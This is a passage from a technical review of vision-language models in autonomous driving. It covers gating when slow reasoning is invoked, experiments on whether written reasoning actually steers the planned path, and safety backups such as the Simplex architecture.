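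The gate can learn only regular patterns in the supervised stage, so it has to learn to react to events in the reinforcement stage. The small penalty for each query adds up to 0.15 if the gate queries at all 150 frames, on a scale where a perfect drive gets 1. When Ang and colleagues halved the penalty, the gate queried at about every second frame and the score hardly changed. When they doubled it, the gate queried at about every eighth frame and the score fell to 65.61.

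| Use of the language model | nuPlan score | No at-fault collision | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (GameFormer) | 62.05 | 86.02 | Not given |
| Every frame (AsyncDriver) | 65.00 | 85.13 | 0.80 s |
| Every fifth frame | 64.27 | Not given | 0.32 s |
| ASSCG without Drop | 66.71 | Not given | Not given |
| ASSCG | 67.28 | 86.99 | 0.32 s |

ASSCG raised AsyncDriver's score by 2.28 points and cut computing time by 60%. It queried at about 19% of frames, nearly the same rate as a fixed schedule that queried every fifth frame, but scored three points higher. Choosing actions at random in the same proportions scored only 62.79, so timing matters. Random choices may also do harm by switching the advice on and off abruptly.

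The drop option accounts for 0.57 points, a quarter of the gain. The gate used it in 12% of frames and at least once in 45% of scenes. Ignoring harmful advice evidently helps, but most of the gain comes from deciding when to refresh the advice and when to keep it.

ASSCG improved the collision term by 1.86 points over AsyncDriver, equivalent to about five of the 279 scenes. Its improvement over GameFormer alone was equivalent to less than three scenes. The simple rule-based planner PDM-Closed still scored slightly higher on collisions, at 87.81. ASSCG therefore seems to remove the small increase in collisions that came with the language model, but there is only weak evidence that the complete system is safer than the fast planner alone.

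Three of the 14 scenario types produced about five sixths of the gain: changing lanes, starting across a junction with traffic lights, and passing a pick-up or drop-off area. The largest improvement, 10.5 points for pick-up or drop-off areas, could come from just two scenes rising from zero to full marks. But ASSCG also raised the score on a larger set of nuPlan scenes, from 75.41 to 77.78, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

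Unwanted advice from a language model can lower driving scores substantially. In traffic-light scenes, GameFormer scored 77.24 without a language model, AsyncDriver scored 64.86 with one, and ASSCG, which gates the language model, scored 73.00. In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian, all three scored between 54 and 57, so neither the language model nor the gate made much difference, even though safety matters a great deal there.

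Even with the gate, 0.32 seconds per frame is three times the interval between the planner's decisions, so the planner would have to keep driving while the language model works. When Ang and colleagues delayed the response to every query by three frames, the score fell only to 66.76. This fits the earlier finding from SWIFT that old guidance does little harm if the fast planner's own commands are prompt.

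A simplified gate tested on NAVSIM chooses between a fast vision-only planner and a slower VLM-based one. It raised the PDM score from 90.8 with the VLM-based planner alone to 91.4, and the collision term from 97.9 to 98.2. On NavHard, a harder set of scenes, the slow planner scored 26.2, the fast one 27.1 and the gated system 28.0. The slow planner did no better than the fast one in the scenes where slow processing is supposed to help most.

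### Models that choose whether to reason

A single model can itself determine when to reason. AutoVLA (2025) learned to output a path either directly or after reasoning step by step. AdaThinkDrive (2025) learned to reason only when doing so improves the path (Chen, He and colleagues, *CAR-VLA*, 2026).

A reward for this purpose has to make unnecessary reasoning unattractive. A simple version is

reward = driving score − cost of reasoning

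Suppose the reward is the driving score minus a penalty of 0.03 for reasoning. On a quiet road, the model's direct path scores 0.90 and its reasoned path 0.91, so answering directly gives a higher reward. At a confusing junction, the scores are 0.60 and 0.85, so reasoning gives a higher reward. After enough examples, the model learns to recognise scenes where reasoning tends to increase the reward. The reward improves safety only to the extent that the driving score reflects it. If the score does not penalise running a red light, for instance, training gives the model no incentive to reason about traffic lights.

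Chen and colleagues argue that deciding when to reason should depend on risk as well as difficulty. A complicated junction may need careful analysis even if nothing dangerous is happening, while a car that suddenly cuts in on a simple road needs a quick response. Their model, CAR-VLA, first labels the scene as simple or complex and as low-risk or high-risk, then uses these labels to determine how to continue.

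| Mode | Scenes | Words and other tokens used for reasoning | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Intuition | Simple, low-risk | 0 | 1.5 s | 20 m |
| Reflex Response | High-risk | 127 | 2.0 s | 28 m |
| Slow Thinking | Complex, low-risk | 505 | 3.5 s | 48 m |

Reflex Response has five short parts: the hazard, its urgency, the possible manoeuvres, the limits on them and the action to take. It is 43% faster than Slow Thinking but half a second slower than answering directly. A car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in that time. The car therefore waits longer for a decision in an emergency than on a quiet road. At the measured response speeds, it would reach a pedestrian 25 metres ahead before it began to brake. The mode makes sense only on much faster hardware, or if a separate process can brake immediately.

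CAR-VLA also has limited information for judging risk. A much larger VLM wrote its training labels after seeing four successive frames from each of three cameras. CAR-VLA learned to reproduce those labels from one frame per camera, which shows movement poorly.

Reinforcement training raised CAR-VLA's PDM score on NAVSIM from 88.1 to 91.1, but its collision term stayed at 98.4 and its time-to-collision term fell from 95.3 to 95.0. The score rose because the model made more progress and left the road less often. AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive, with PDM scores of 89.1 and 90.3, also have collision terms of 98.4. DriveVLA-W0, which does not reason in words, has a collision term of 98.7. These results show no sign that letting a model choose when to reason reduces collisions.

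Chen and colleagues give two examples in which CAR-VLA recognised a pedestrian and slowed down while AutoVLA planned to keep going. The examples show what the urgent mode is meant to do, but to measure its value, the researchers would need to compare the full model with one that handles high-risk scenes in one of the other modes.

### Alpamayo 2 Edge

NVIDIA has brought adaptive reasoning close to the speed a car needs. Its Alpamayo 2 Edge, a VLA with two billion parameters, writes a causal explanation only when needed and otherwise generates a path directly. On the company's in-car computer, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.4 metres in that time.

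NVIDIA reports a separate 48.9% improvement in closed-loop driving performance, comparing the model after closed-loop reinforcement learning with the best version without this training. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that in NVIDIA's training system, AlpaGym, the model learns by driving in AlpaSim, which exposes compounding errors that recorded data miss.

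A model with no written reasoning could benefit from such training in the same way. For example, Senna-2's VLM gives only commands, but the system's at-fault collision rate fell by about a third after closed-loop training. To isolate the effect of adaptive reasoning, NVIDIA would have to compare the fully trained model's collisions when it always reasons, when it never reasons, and when it chooses whether to reason.

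### Recognising danger before reasoning about it

Every gate has to detect signs of possible danger before any reasoning has taken place, even though reasoning is supposed to reveal dangers that the fast process would miss. A gate that could reliably identify every danger would already be doing much of the slow process's work.

The gate's task is easier if it only needs to recognise that something is wrong. A driver can notice an unusual shape in the road and slow down before working out that it is a mattress. To test whether simple warning signs are enough, Ling and colleagues tried several different gates with SimLingo.

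| Gate | Frames with written language | Success rate on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 71.0% |
| Steering angle | 8% | 70.7% |
| Speed | 30% | 71.8% |
| Complexity of the route | 17% | 71.4% |
| BLUE | 21% | 76.2% |

Gates based on speed, steering or complexity did no better than random choice, given that scores varied by about one point between runs, and sometimes two. BLUE instead uses SimLingo's hidden state, the network's internal values just before it would start generating text. To train the gate, Ling and colleagues ran about 400 other routes with and without language, then marked the stretches where language had made the difference between success and failure.

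BLUE's advantage of about five points is much larger than the spread. BLUE also raised success in emergency-braking scenes, the result most relevant to collisions, from 81.7% with the original SimLingo to 93.3%. On much longer CARLA routes, the infraction score rose from 0.38 to 0.43 even though the agent completed 84% of the distance instead of 70%.

When Ling and colleagues gave SimLingo a gate trained for CriticVLA, a different driving model, SimLingo succeeded on only 71.6% of routes. The gate had not learned to recognise danger in general. The moments when language helps depend heavily on the model and its weaknesses, so engineers have to retrain the gate for each new model.

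While developing DualDriveVLA, Ang and colleagues tried to predict from hidden features which of their two planners would do better, with little success. Their best gate of this kind scored 90.96, compared with 90.80 for the VLM-based planner alone and 93.58 for a perfect choice between the two. The result may differ from BLUE's because BLUE chooses between two ways of using one model, while DualDriveVLA chooses between two separately trained planners. A model's hidden features may carry some information about its own likely mistakes but little about how another model would drive.

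BLUE also reduced collisions on NAVSIM, where Ling and colleagues applied it to ReCogDrive. The collision score, where higher is better, was 97.6 with language in every scene, 98.2 without language and 98.5 with the gate. As with AsyncDriver, using the slow process constantly led to the most collisions. But ReCogDrive wrote its path as text when it used language and otherwise passed its hidden state to a trained planner, so the difference may reflect how it produced the path more than the value of reasoning.

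BLUE's gate also has the advantage of reading the large model's hidden state, which a gate for a truly fast process could not do. The large model must process the image first. Judging from the average times, this takes about 0.3 seconds without language, and a step with language takes about 1.4 seconds. The gate cuts the average from 1.4 to 0.55 seconds but does not shorten the steps in which the model writes, and these may be the steps where the agent most needs help. At 50 km/h the car would travel 19 metres during each one. Bench2Drive does not count this delay because it pauses the simulator while the model runs.

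BLUE helped SimLingo in unfamiliar scenes too, but success rates there stayed well below those in familiar scenes. On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar scenes, which include animals crossing and fully blocked roads, BLUE raised the success rate from 55.0% to 59.0%. In the benchmark's familiar types of scene, it raised the rate from 79.3% to 84.0%. A gate can only choose between the two ways of driving, so it cannot help when both fail.

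A gate that relies on the fast planner's own features may miss what the planner misses. DualDriveVLA's scorer has a separate image network, so it has some chance of detecting what the planner missed. ASSCG's nuPlan results provide little evidence about this problem, because the simulator gave the gate the true positions of all road users.

### Missed hazards and needless calls

If the gate calls the slow process more often, it misses fewer dangerous decisions but makes more needless calls. For example, suppose a car makes 100,000 decisions, and the fast process would cause a crash in 100 of them. The slow process would prevent 80% of these crashes if the gate called it. On each of the other 99,900 decisions, a call is needless and carries a small risk of causing a crash through delay or bad advice.

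| Gate | Hazards it catches | Needless calls | Crashes if 1 needless call in 2,000 causes one | Crashes if 1 in 200 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Calls rarely | 50 | 999 (1%) | 60 | 65 |
| Calls often | 90 | 19,980 (20%) | 38 | 128 |
| Always calls | 100 | 99,900 (100%) | 70 | 520 |

With the gate that calls often, for example, the slow process prevents 72 of the 100 crashes, leaving 28. The gate's 19,980 needless calls cause about 10 more crashes at the lower risk and 100 more at the higher risk.

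At the lower risk of needless advice causing a crash, the best gate calls the slow process often, because missing a hazard is the more dangerous error. At the higher risk, the same gate is worse than having no slow process at all. The safest setting therefore depends on how often needless advice causes a crash. None of the experiments above measures this rate directly, and it would differ between a model that delays the car and one that advises a fast planner in the background.

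Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a gate. A gate that never called would be right in 99.9% of these decisions, since only 100 in 100,000 need a call, but it would prevent no crashes. The gate that calls often would be right only about 80% of the time, but at the lower risk it would prevent 62 of the 100 crashes.

Many of the training methods also discourage calls to the slow process when the expected benefit is small. AdaDrive uses a margin, ASSCG penalises each query, and BLUE's labels require language to raise a route's success rate by more than ten percentage points. This saves computation and avoids some bad advice. But a rare hazard contributes little to an average benefit, so a gate designed for safety would need a much larger penalty for missing a hazard than for making a needless call, at least where the slow process can advise without delaying the car.

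## Does the written reasoning change how the car drives?

A gate that decides when to reason is useful only if the reasoning affects how the car drives. A driving model could write that it will slow down for a pedestrian while a separate part of the network draws the path from the camera images alone. The written reasoning would then have no effect on the braking and could not prevent a collision, however good it was. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this post-hoc rationalisation in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, and consider it the core risk of models that describe a scene in words before they act.

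Training on reasoning could still help a model whose path ignores the text. To learn to write "yield to the cyclist", a network has to represent the cyclist internally, and its planner may use the same internal features. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful in this way, as a scaffold during training. There are thus two claims, and each needs its own test:

- **Training on reasoning improves driving.** To test this, researchers train the same model with and without written reasoning, then compare how the two versions drive.
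- **The content of the reasoning influences the path during a drive.** To test this, they keep the model and the scene fixed, change the text, and measure how far the path moves.

Ling and colleagues tested SimLingo with and without written text, but their tests do not settle whether the content of the text changes how the car drives, because switching the text off removes much more than its meaning. Even if a model does follow its own reasoning, this makes it safer only if the reasoning is right.

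### Training with and without reasoning

The best-known positive result comes from *Alpamayo-R1*. NVIDIA fine-tuned two versions of one base model on the same recorded driving. One learned only to predict the car's path, and the other learned to write a short causal explanation first. Both drove 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim.

| Measure | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
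| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| AlpaSim score (km between incidents) | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| AlpaSim score, at-fault incidents only | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The AlpaSim score is higher almost entirely because the car left the road less often. Departures fell from about 13 scenes to 8, while close encounters fell from about three scenes to two. NVIDIA calls the latter a 25% reduction, but a difference of one scene is well within the spread of the results, and the at-fault score did not change. The test did not count collisions separately. Fewer road departures matter for safety, but they are not evidence that reasoning helps a car avoid other road users.

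On difficult recorded scenes, the version with reasoning also planned paths closer to the human driver's. The average error, taking the best of six attempts, fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. A third version, which wrote meta-actions but no explanation, had an error of 0.93 metres, so naming the manoeuvre alone gave about half the gain.

These comparisons test both claims at once, because the version trained on reasoning also wrote its reasoning during the test. NVIDIA could test the claims separately by running that version with the reasoning text removed. The part of Alpamayo-R1 that draws the path reads the model's stored internal state, which covers the images and the car's recent motion as well as the text. It can therefore use the text but does not have to.

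Other studies suggest that a model can plan well without writing out its reasoning. OneVL, one of the models in Tang and colleagues' survey, replaces the written text with a few internal states. It achieved a PDM score of 88.8 in 4.5 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.3 in 6.6 seconds. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without written reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found planning could stay strong without the reasoning, and even without images, but got worse without the background information the models received as text.

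Improving the written reasoning can even make it agree less with the path. When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward a small version of Alpamayo-R1 for good explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for agreement between text and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A separate reward for agreement raised that score to 0.85.

Close encounters in the planned paths fell from 6.9% to 5.8% with the reward for explanations and were at 6.2% after NVIDIA added the reward for agreement. They fell to 3.7% only when training also penalised paths that led to a collision, a penalty that a planner without language could learn from too.

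### Changing the words while the scene stays the same

Manalu and colleagues tested the influence of content directly in four VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The last is a later version of Alpamayo-R1 that NVIDIA trained further by reinforcement learning. The test has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a recorded scene and plans a path.
2. Software replaces the reasoning with an edited version, and the model plans again from the same images.
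3. The software measures the average distance between the two paths.
4. It subtracts the distance that a harmless paraphrase causes, since any change of wording can move the path slightly.

Some edits removed the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Others changed the decision, such as from "nudge left" to "nudge right". For comparison, Manalu and colleagues also measured how far the path moved when the cameras went blank. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, another dataset of real driving.

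| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.39 m | 0.20 m | 0.02 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
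| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the written reasoning changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5's path, by contrast, hardly changed when the text was removed, but it changed clearly with every edit that altered the decision. Alpamayo-R1's path changed when the decision was rewritten, but only slightly when it was negated.

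Even in Alpamayo 1.5, the largest effect of changing the reasoning was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. That is a demanding comparison, because a car without cameras has lost nearly everything it needs. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. The edited text also contradicted the images, so a small response may be sensible.

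Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found the same difference between ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA. On a drive along an empty road with a green light, they replaced each model's text at every step. As a check, they first reinserted the model's own text, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

Inserting a passage that ORION had written itself, and that made it slow down, shortened its planned path in 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Putting the words of the passage in random order had nearly the same effect, shortening the path in 81% of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had a larger effect, shortening the path in 90% of steps, by 0.85 metres. ORION's path therefore depends on its text, but through some pattern learned in training that has little to do with the text's meaning.

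Alpamayo 1.5's driving changed with the content of the text. After 5.9 seconds on an empty road, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less when the text described a stopped car than with the model's own reasoning, and 14.9 metres less when it described a pedestrian. On another route, the model repeatedly got stuck because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. It failed to finish the route in all four trials, but finished in all four when given text with an instruction to accelerate.

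These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 on real images, which differ from CARLA's computer-generated streets. Nguyen and colleagues expect that the model's weaker vision in CARLA gave the text more influence than usual, so they treat the distances as upper bounds. ORION's training data came from CARLA, so its result does not have this problem.

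In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They replaced the reasoning of four models with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres. Alpamayo 1.5 kept the same path whichever inputs they hid, and OpenREAD, another VLA, kept the same path whenever it had the images. But they tested a single scene, so the result shows only that the text does not always affect the path. It cannot outweigh an average over 349 scenes, in which Alpamayo 1.5's path clearly changed.

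Chembu and colleagues also ran a broader test of 1,000 hypothetical changes, such as supposing that a green light had been red. The prompt described each change, but the images stayed the same. ORION planned essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, SimLingo in 80.4% and Alpamayo 1.5 in 34.0%. Alpamayo 1.5 changed its path in the right direction in only 16.8%. This is further evidence that words alone rarely redirect these planners well, though it is not necessarily a fault for a model to plan from its camera images rather than a hypothetical prompt.

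Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about cause and effect had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the error of the planned path. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

### Agreement between the words and the path

A car's text can match its driving without causing it, though a passenger who reads "slowing for the red light" as the car slows will naturally take the sentence as the reason. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often text and driving matched, and ORION did best. In most situations, its stated intention matched its change of speed over more than 80% of the distance driven. But scrambled words affected its path as much as sentences did, and the text and path agreed because both followed from the same images.

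Alpamayo 1.5's driving agreed with its text less often, although the text influenced the driving more. When the model was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car it was approaching, agreement was only 13%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the model brakes early and is soon crawling, while its text still calls for slowing down.

The contrast is similar for direction. Manalu and colleagues looked at unedited reasoning in which the model wrote that the car would move left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on.

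| Model and dataset | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. This may be partly due to the measure, because their sentences often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up on the right. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction such as "turn left", which could produce both the matching sentence and the matching path.

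Manalu and colleagues then edited the images instead of the text. They erased the object the model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning consistently left the object out, which shows that the text responds to the scene. But the new path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

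Conversely, another study found that small changes to the images could alter Alpamayo-R1's path, even to the point of a collision, while the written explanation stayed the same (cited in Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing Is Not Steering*). A monitor that checks only the explanation would miss such an error.

### False reasoning and obstacles on the road

Mistakes in the written reasoning can be dangerous when it influences the car's path. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the road in the CARLA simulator and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with a statement that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped when it used its own reasoning, but with the false statement it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The statement had no effect when the obstacle was a car blocking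 the lane.

The car apparently followed the false text when the obstacle was hard to see. This is especially dangerous because the model's description is also more likely to omit a small or partly hidden pedestrian. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 metres away, Alpamayo 1.5's own text omitted the pedestrian in about a quarter of steps and mentioned something that was not there in 18%. These figures come from images unfamiliar to the model, and omitting a pedestrian is less harmful than stating that the road is clear. The collision rates are also rough, because there were only four trials per obstacle.

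ORION has the opposite weakness, in that its path hardly depends on meaning. It reported objects that were not there in 60% to 72% of steps in the same kind of scene at distances over 10 metres, but these errors did less harm because they had little effect on the path. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a model that acts on its reasoning benefits when the reasoning is right but also carries its mistakes into the driving.

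### Correcting the reasoning during a drive

If the text influences the path, correcting the text should improve the driving. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tried this with Alpamayo 1.5, leaving the model itself unchanged. They trained a second model, with four billion parameters, to supervise the writing:

1. After each token, the second model estimates the probability that the finished reasoning will be correct.
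2. While the estimate is high, Alpamayo 1.5 writes as usual.
3. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the second model rates the ten most likely next tokens and makes those that lead towards correct reasoning more likely.
4. Alpamayo 1.5 plans its path using the finished text.

The share of reasoning that a large language model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. With a different judge and a smaller sample, it rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. Karnik and colleagues then ran 888 clips in AlpaSim with and without the corrections. They also reported results for 300 hard clips, in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded drive. In the table below, the number of collisions and the row for the remaining clips are calculated from their percentages.

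| Clips | Collisions, uncorrected | Collisions, corrected | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 888 | 16.2% (144) | 15.3% (136) | No |
| 300 hard clips | 15.3% (46) | 10.7% (32) | Yes |
| Other 588 clips | 16.7% (98) | 17.7% (104) | Not tested |

Over the full set, there were eight fewer collisions with the corrections than without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The car left the road in 16.0% of clips with or without them. But it stayed significantly closer to the recorded drive with the corrections, so they clearly affected its behaviour.

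The result for the hard clips is more promising, with 14 fewer collisions. But that leaves six more in the other clips, and a real car would have to handle both kinds. Choosing clips because the uncorrected car did badly in them also favours the second run, as with LeapAD's nine selected routes. A comparison method partly controls for this bias. It had Alpamayo 1.5 write four explanations and use the best, and its collision rate on the same hard clips did not fall.

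Substantially better reasoning does not necessarily make the driving safer. In the same comparison, picking the best of four explanations raised the share of correct reasoning by ten percentage points, but the collision rate over the full set stayed at 16.3%.

Braking also appeared more than twice as often in the corrected model's reasoning on the hard clips (6,066 times compared with 2,701), and the model exceeded the recorded driver's speed by a smaller margin. Some of the benefit may therefore come from caution, as in Jia and Li's experiments, where one sentence of general advice outperformed stored experience. Comparing the corrected model with a version that inserts "slow down" at random moments would show how much the correctness of the reasoning added.

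The corrections increase computing time by 81%, to about 2.3 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h travels 32 metres in that time.

### Stated facts as limits on the path

Reasoning can also come from a model outside the planner. Jain and colleagues used Drive-JEPA, a planner without language that proposes 32 paths and picks the one it rates highest. They kept its weights fixed and trained a VLM to write facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the vehicle ahead and how far the road is clear. They gave these facts to the planner in two ways.

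The first method added the facts to the input of a learned component. One such component chose among the planner's paths, and another was a retrained version of the part that proposes and rates them. The second method was a fixed rule that removed any path that conflicted with the facts, for instance by crossing the stop line at a red light or passing within half a metre of another road user. The planner then chose the path it had rated highest among those left.

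Jain and colleagues tested both on NavHard with an extended PDM score, which also penalises running red lights. Each result in the table has its own baseline, because the learned components drove worse than the original planner even without the facts.

| Use of the facts | Score without facts | Score with facts | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choice of path | 36.7 | 35.5 | −2.9 to +0.6 |
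| Retrained planner component | 40.8 | 39.4 | −3.4 to +0.6 |
| Fixed rule, VLM's facts | 41.2 | 43.6 | +0.1 to +4.7 |
| Fixed rule, exact facts | 41.2 | 45.6 | +2.4 to +6.4 |

When Jain and colleagues removed the facts, the learned component that chose among paths changed its choice in more than a third of frames. However, it did not choose better with the facts than without them. Showing that reasoning helps therefore requires evidence that it improves driving, as well as evidence that intervening on it changes the path.

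The fixed rule raised the score, but the facts it used may not have caused the improvement. If a planner often chooses badly, rejecting its top-ranked path can help whatever the reason for rejecting it. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control that switched to the next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. The rule scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with an interval from −0.1 to +4.2, so it is plausible but unproven that the facts helped. With exact facts from the map and annotations, the advantage over a matching control was 3.6 points and clearly above zero.

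Accurate facts would therefore probably help, but the VLM's facts were often wrong. It missed about a third of red lights in real images and reported a clear road in a fifth of the scenes where the car had to stop. When the rule changed the path, the stated reason matched the simulator state in only 40% of cases.

In a stronger version of the planner, the facts only limited how far the car could travel. This limit raised the score by 0.3 points on NavHard but lowered it by 2.0 on ordinary NAVSIM scenes. On the ordinary scenes where the original planner failed, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points. Facts from unrelated scenes helped about as much, which again suggests that the gain came from stopping earlier.

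Unlike the learned components, the rule lets an engineer see which fact led it to reject each path and check whether that fact was true.

### Why the models differ

Models connect the text to the path in different ways. ORION passes its reasoning to the planner through a single internal vector, which may preserve little of a sentence's meaning. In Alpamayo, the path decoder can read the stored state of every word. AutoVLA generates its path as tokens directly after the text, but the path still depended more on whether text was present than on what it meant, so access to the words does not ensure that the path follows their meaning.

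Training seems to matter more. Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as the newer Alpamayo 1.5, but Nguyen and colleagues found that text affected it three to five times less. The newer model's reinforcement learning is the likely cause, since it was meant to make the path follow the text. Manalu and colleagues describe this training as the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues also mention a stronger language model and more training data, so it is uncertain how much of the effect is due to reinforcement learning.

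The same kind of training does not always work. Karnik and colleagues also corrected the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model trained with reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Its statements about whether the arm was holding an object went from 69% to 90% correct, but its success rate over 1,509 tasks stayed at 78% to 79%. In a smaller test, the model did at least as well with gibberish or no text as with its own reasoning.

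### LeapAD's words and commands

LeapAD's decision-making model receives only text, and the controller carries out the command at the end of the model's reasoning. No component can plan a path from the images without using the text, so the car cannot follow a different command from the one written. Alpamayo 1.5 apparently can write "left" and plan a path to the right.

Writing the command last also makes the reasoning part of the input from which the model computes the command. The reasoning can therefore influence the command, but does not necessarily do so. The model could effectively choose "stop" from the scene description and the retrieved examples, then write reasoning that fits that choice. AutoVLA is the closest parallel among the tested models because it also generates its decision after its text, and the meaning of that text was not the main influence on its decision.

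LeapAD probably depends more on its written reasoning than AutoVLA does. Its command is an ordinary word that repeats the conclusion of that reasoning, and a language model that has just written "the car should stop" will almost always continue with "stop". But the conclusion itself may depend little on the steps before it.

Researchers could run a simple experiment in which they keep the description and examples, replace the reasoning paragraph with one that supports a different command, and see whether the command changes. They could also leave the paragraph out and count collisions. Ma and colleagues' tests of retrieval show that the input matters but don't establish whether the paragraph affects the command.

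Reflection could work even if the paragraph has no influence, because the small model could copy only the corrected decision. In that case, the model could skip its written reasoning and give the command immediately, which would make the fast process considerably faster.

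## Collision checks and prediction around the decision-maker

LeapAD's controller carries out the small model's commands without receiving the positions of other vehicles, so it would execute an "accelerate" command even behind a stationary truck. Many newer systems supplement the slow and fast processes with a component that predicts the result of an action or blocks actions that look unsafe.

### A simple controller with the final say

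The proven backup controller and monitor mentioned earlier are parts of an established design called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) calls the backup the "safe controller" and the unproven part the "high-performance controller". *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

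In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha (2008) explains the idea using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small checker confirms that its output is in order, and the slow program takes over whenever the output is wrong or late. The final list is then always correct.

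The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its backup uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions an aircraft system with an even simpler backup, which only performs a preset roll and pull.

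A driving command is harder to check than a sorted list, because no quick test can show that it is correct. Lui Sha's rule is to reject any command that might take the system into a state the safe controller can't handle, and to allow all others. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states that the safe controller can handle "recoverable".

Based on the stopping distances worked out earlier, the state of a car approaching a stationary truck at 50 km/h is recoverable only while the gap is at least the braking distance of 13.8 metres. The car keeps moving between checks, so a monitor that checks ten times a second has to switch at about 15.2 metres, and one that checks twice a second has to switch at about 20.7 metres.

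Engineers can also use several backups. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses a design with two, in which the second takes over when the conditions for using the first no longer hold. In every version, the guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the monitor run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, and only if a fault in the complex controller cannot corrupt them.

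Neither process in LeapAD meets these conditions. GPT-4 does not run in every cycle. The small model's output carries no guarantee, and the model cannot independently check its own decisions. If the small model fails to command a stop, no other component can. In Simplex terms, both language models are high-performance controllers, and LeapAD has no safe controller or monitor.

### Showing a fast model the result of each action

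A less strict approach is to predict what each action would lead to and leave the choice to the decision-maker. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) tested this in *Jev with Foresight* using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among predefined answers without generating text. Every half second, Jev selects one of five meta-actions: speed up, slow down, continue, change lanes to the left, or change lanes to the right.

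For each action, a small language model predicts how the nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds. Ordinary code then calculates whether the car would collide, how close it would come to a collision, and what lane and speed it would end up in. Jev receives the results as short phrases, with an instruction to avoid dangerous actions if a safe one exists. The whole decision takes about 0.25 seconds.

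Qu and colleagues ran 500 drives in a simulated motorway merge and 500 in replayed traffic from two congested Californian freeways. The replayed vehicles followed their recordings but could brake for the test car. In the control version, Jev received a text description of the scene instead of the predicted consequences.

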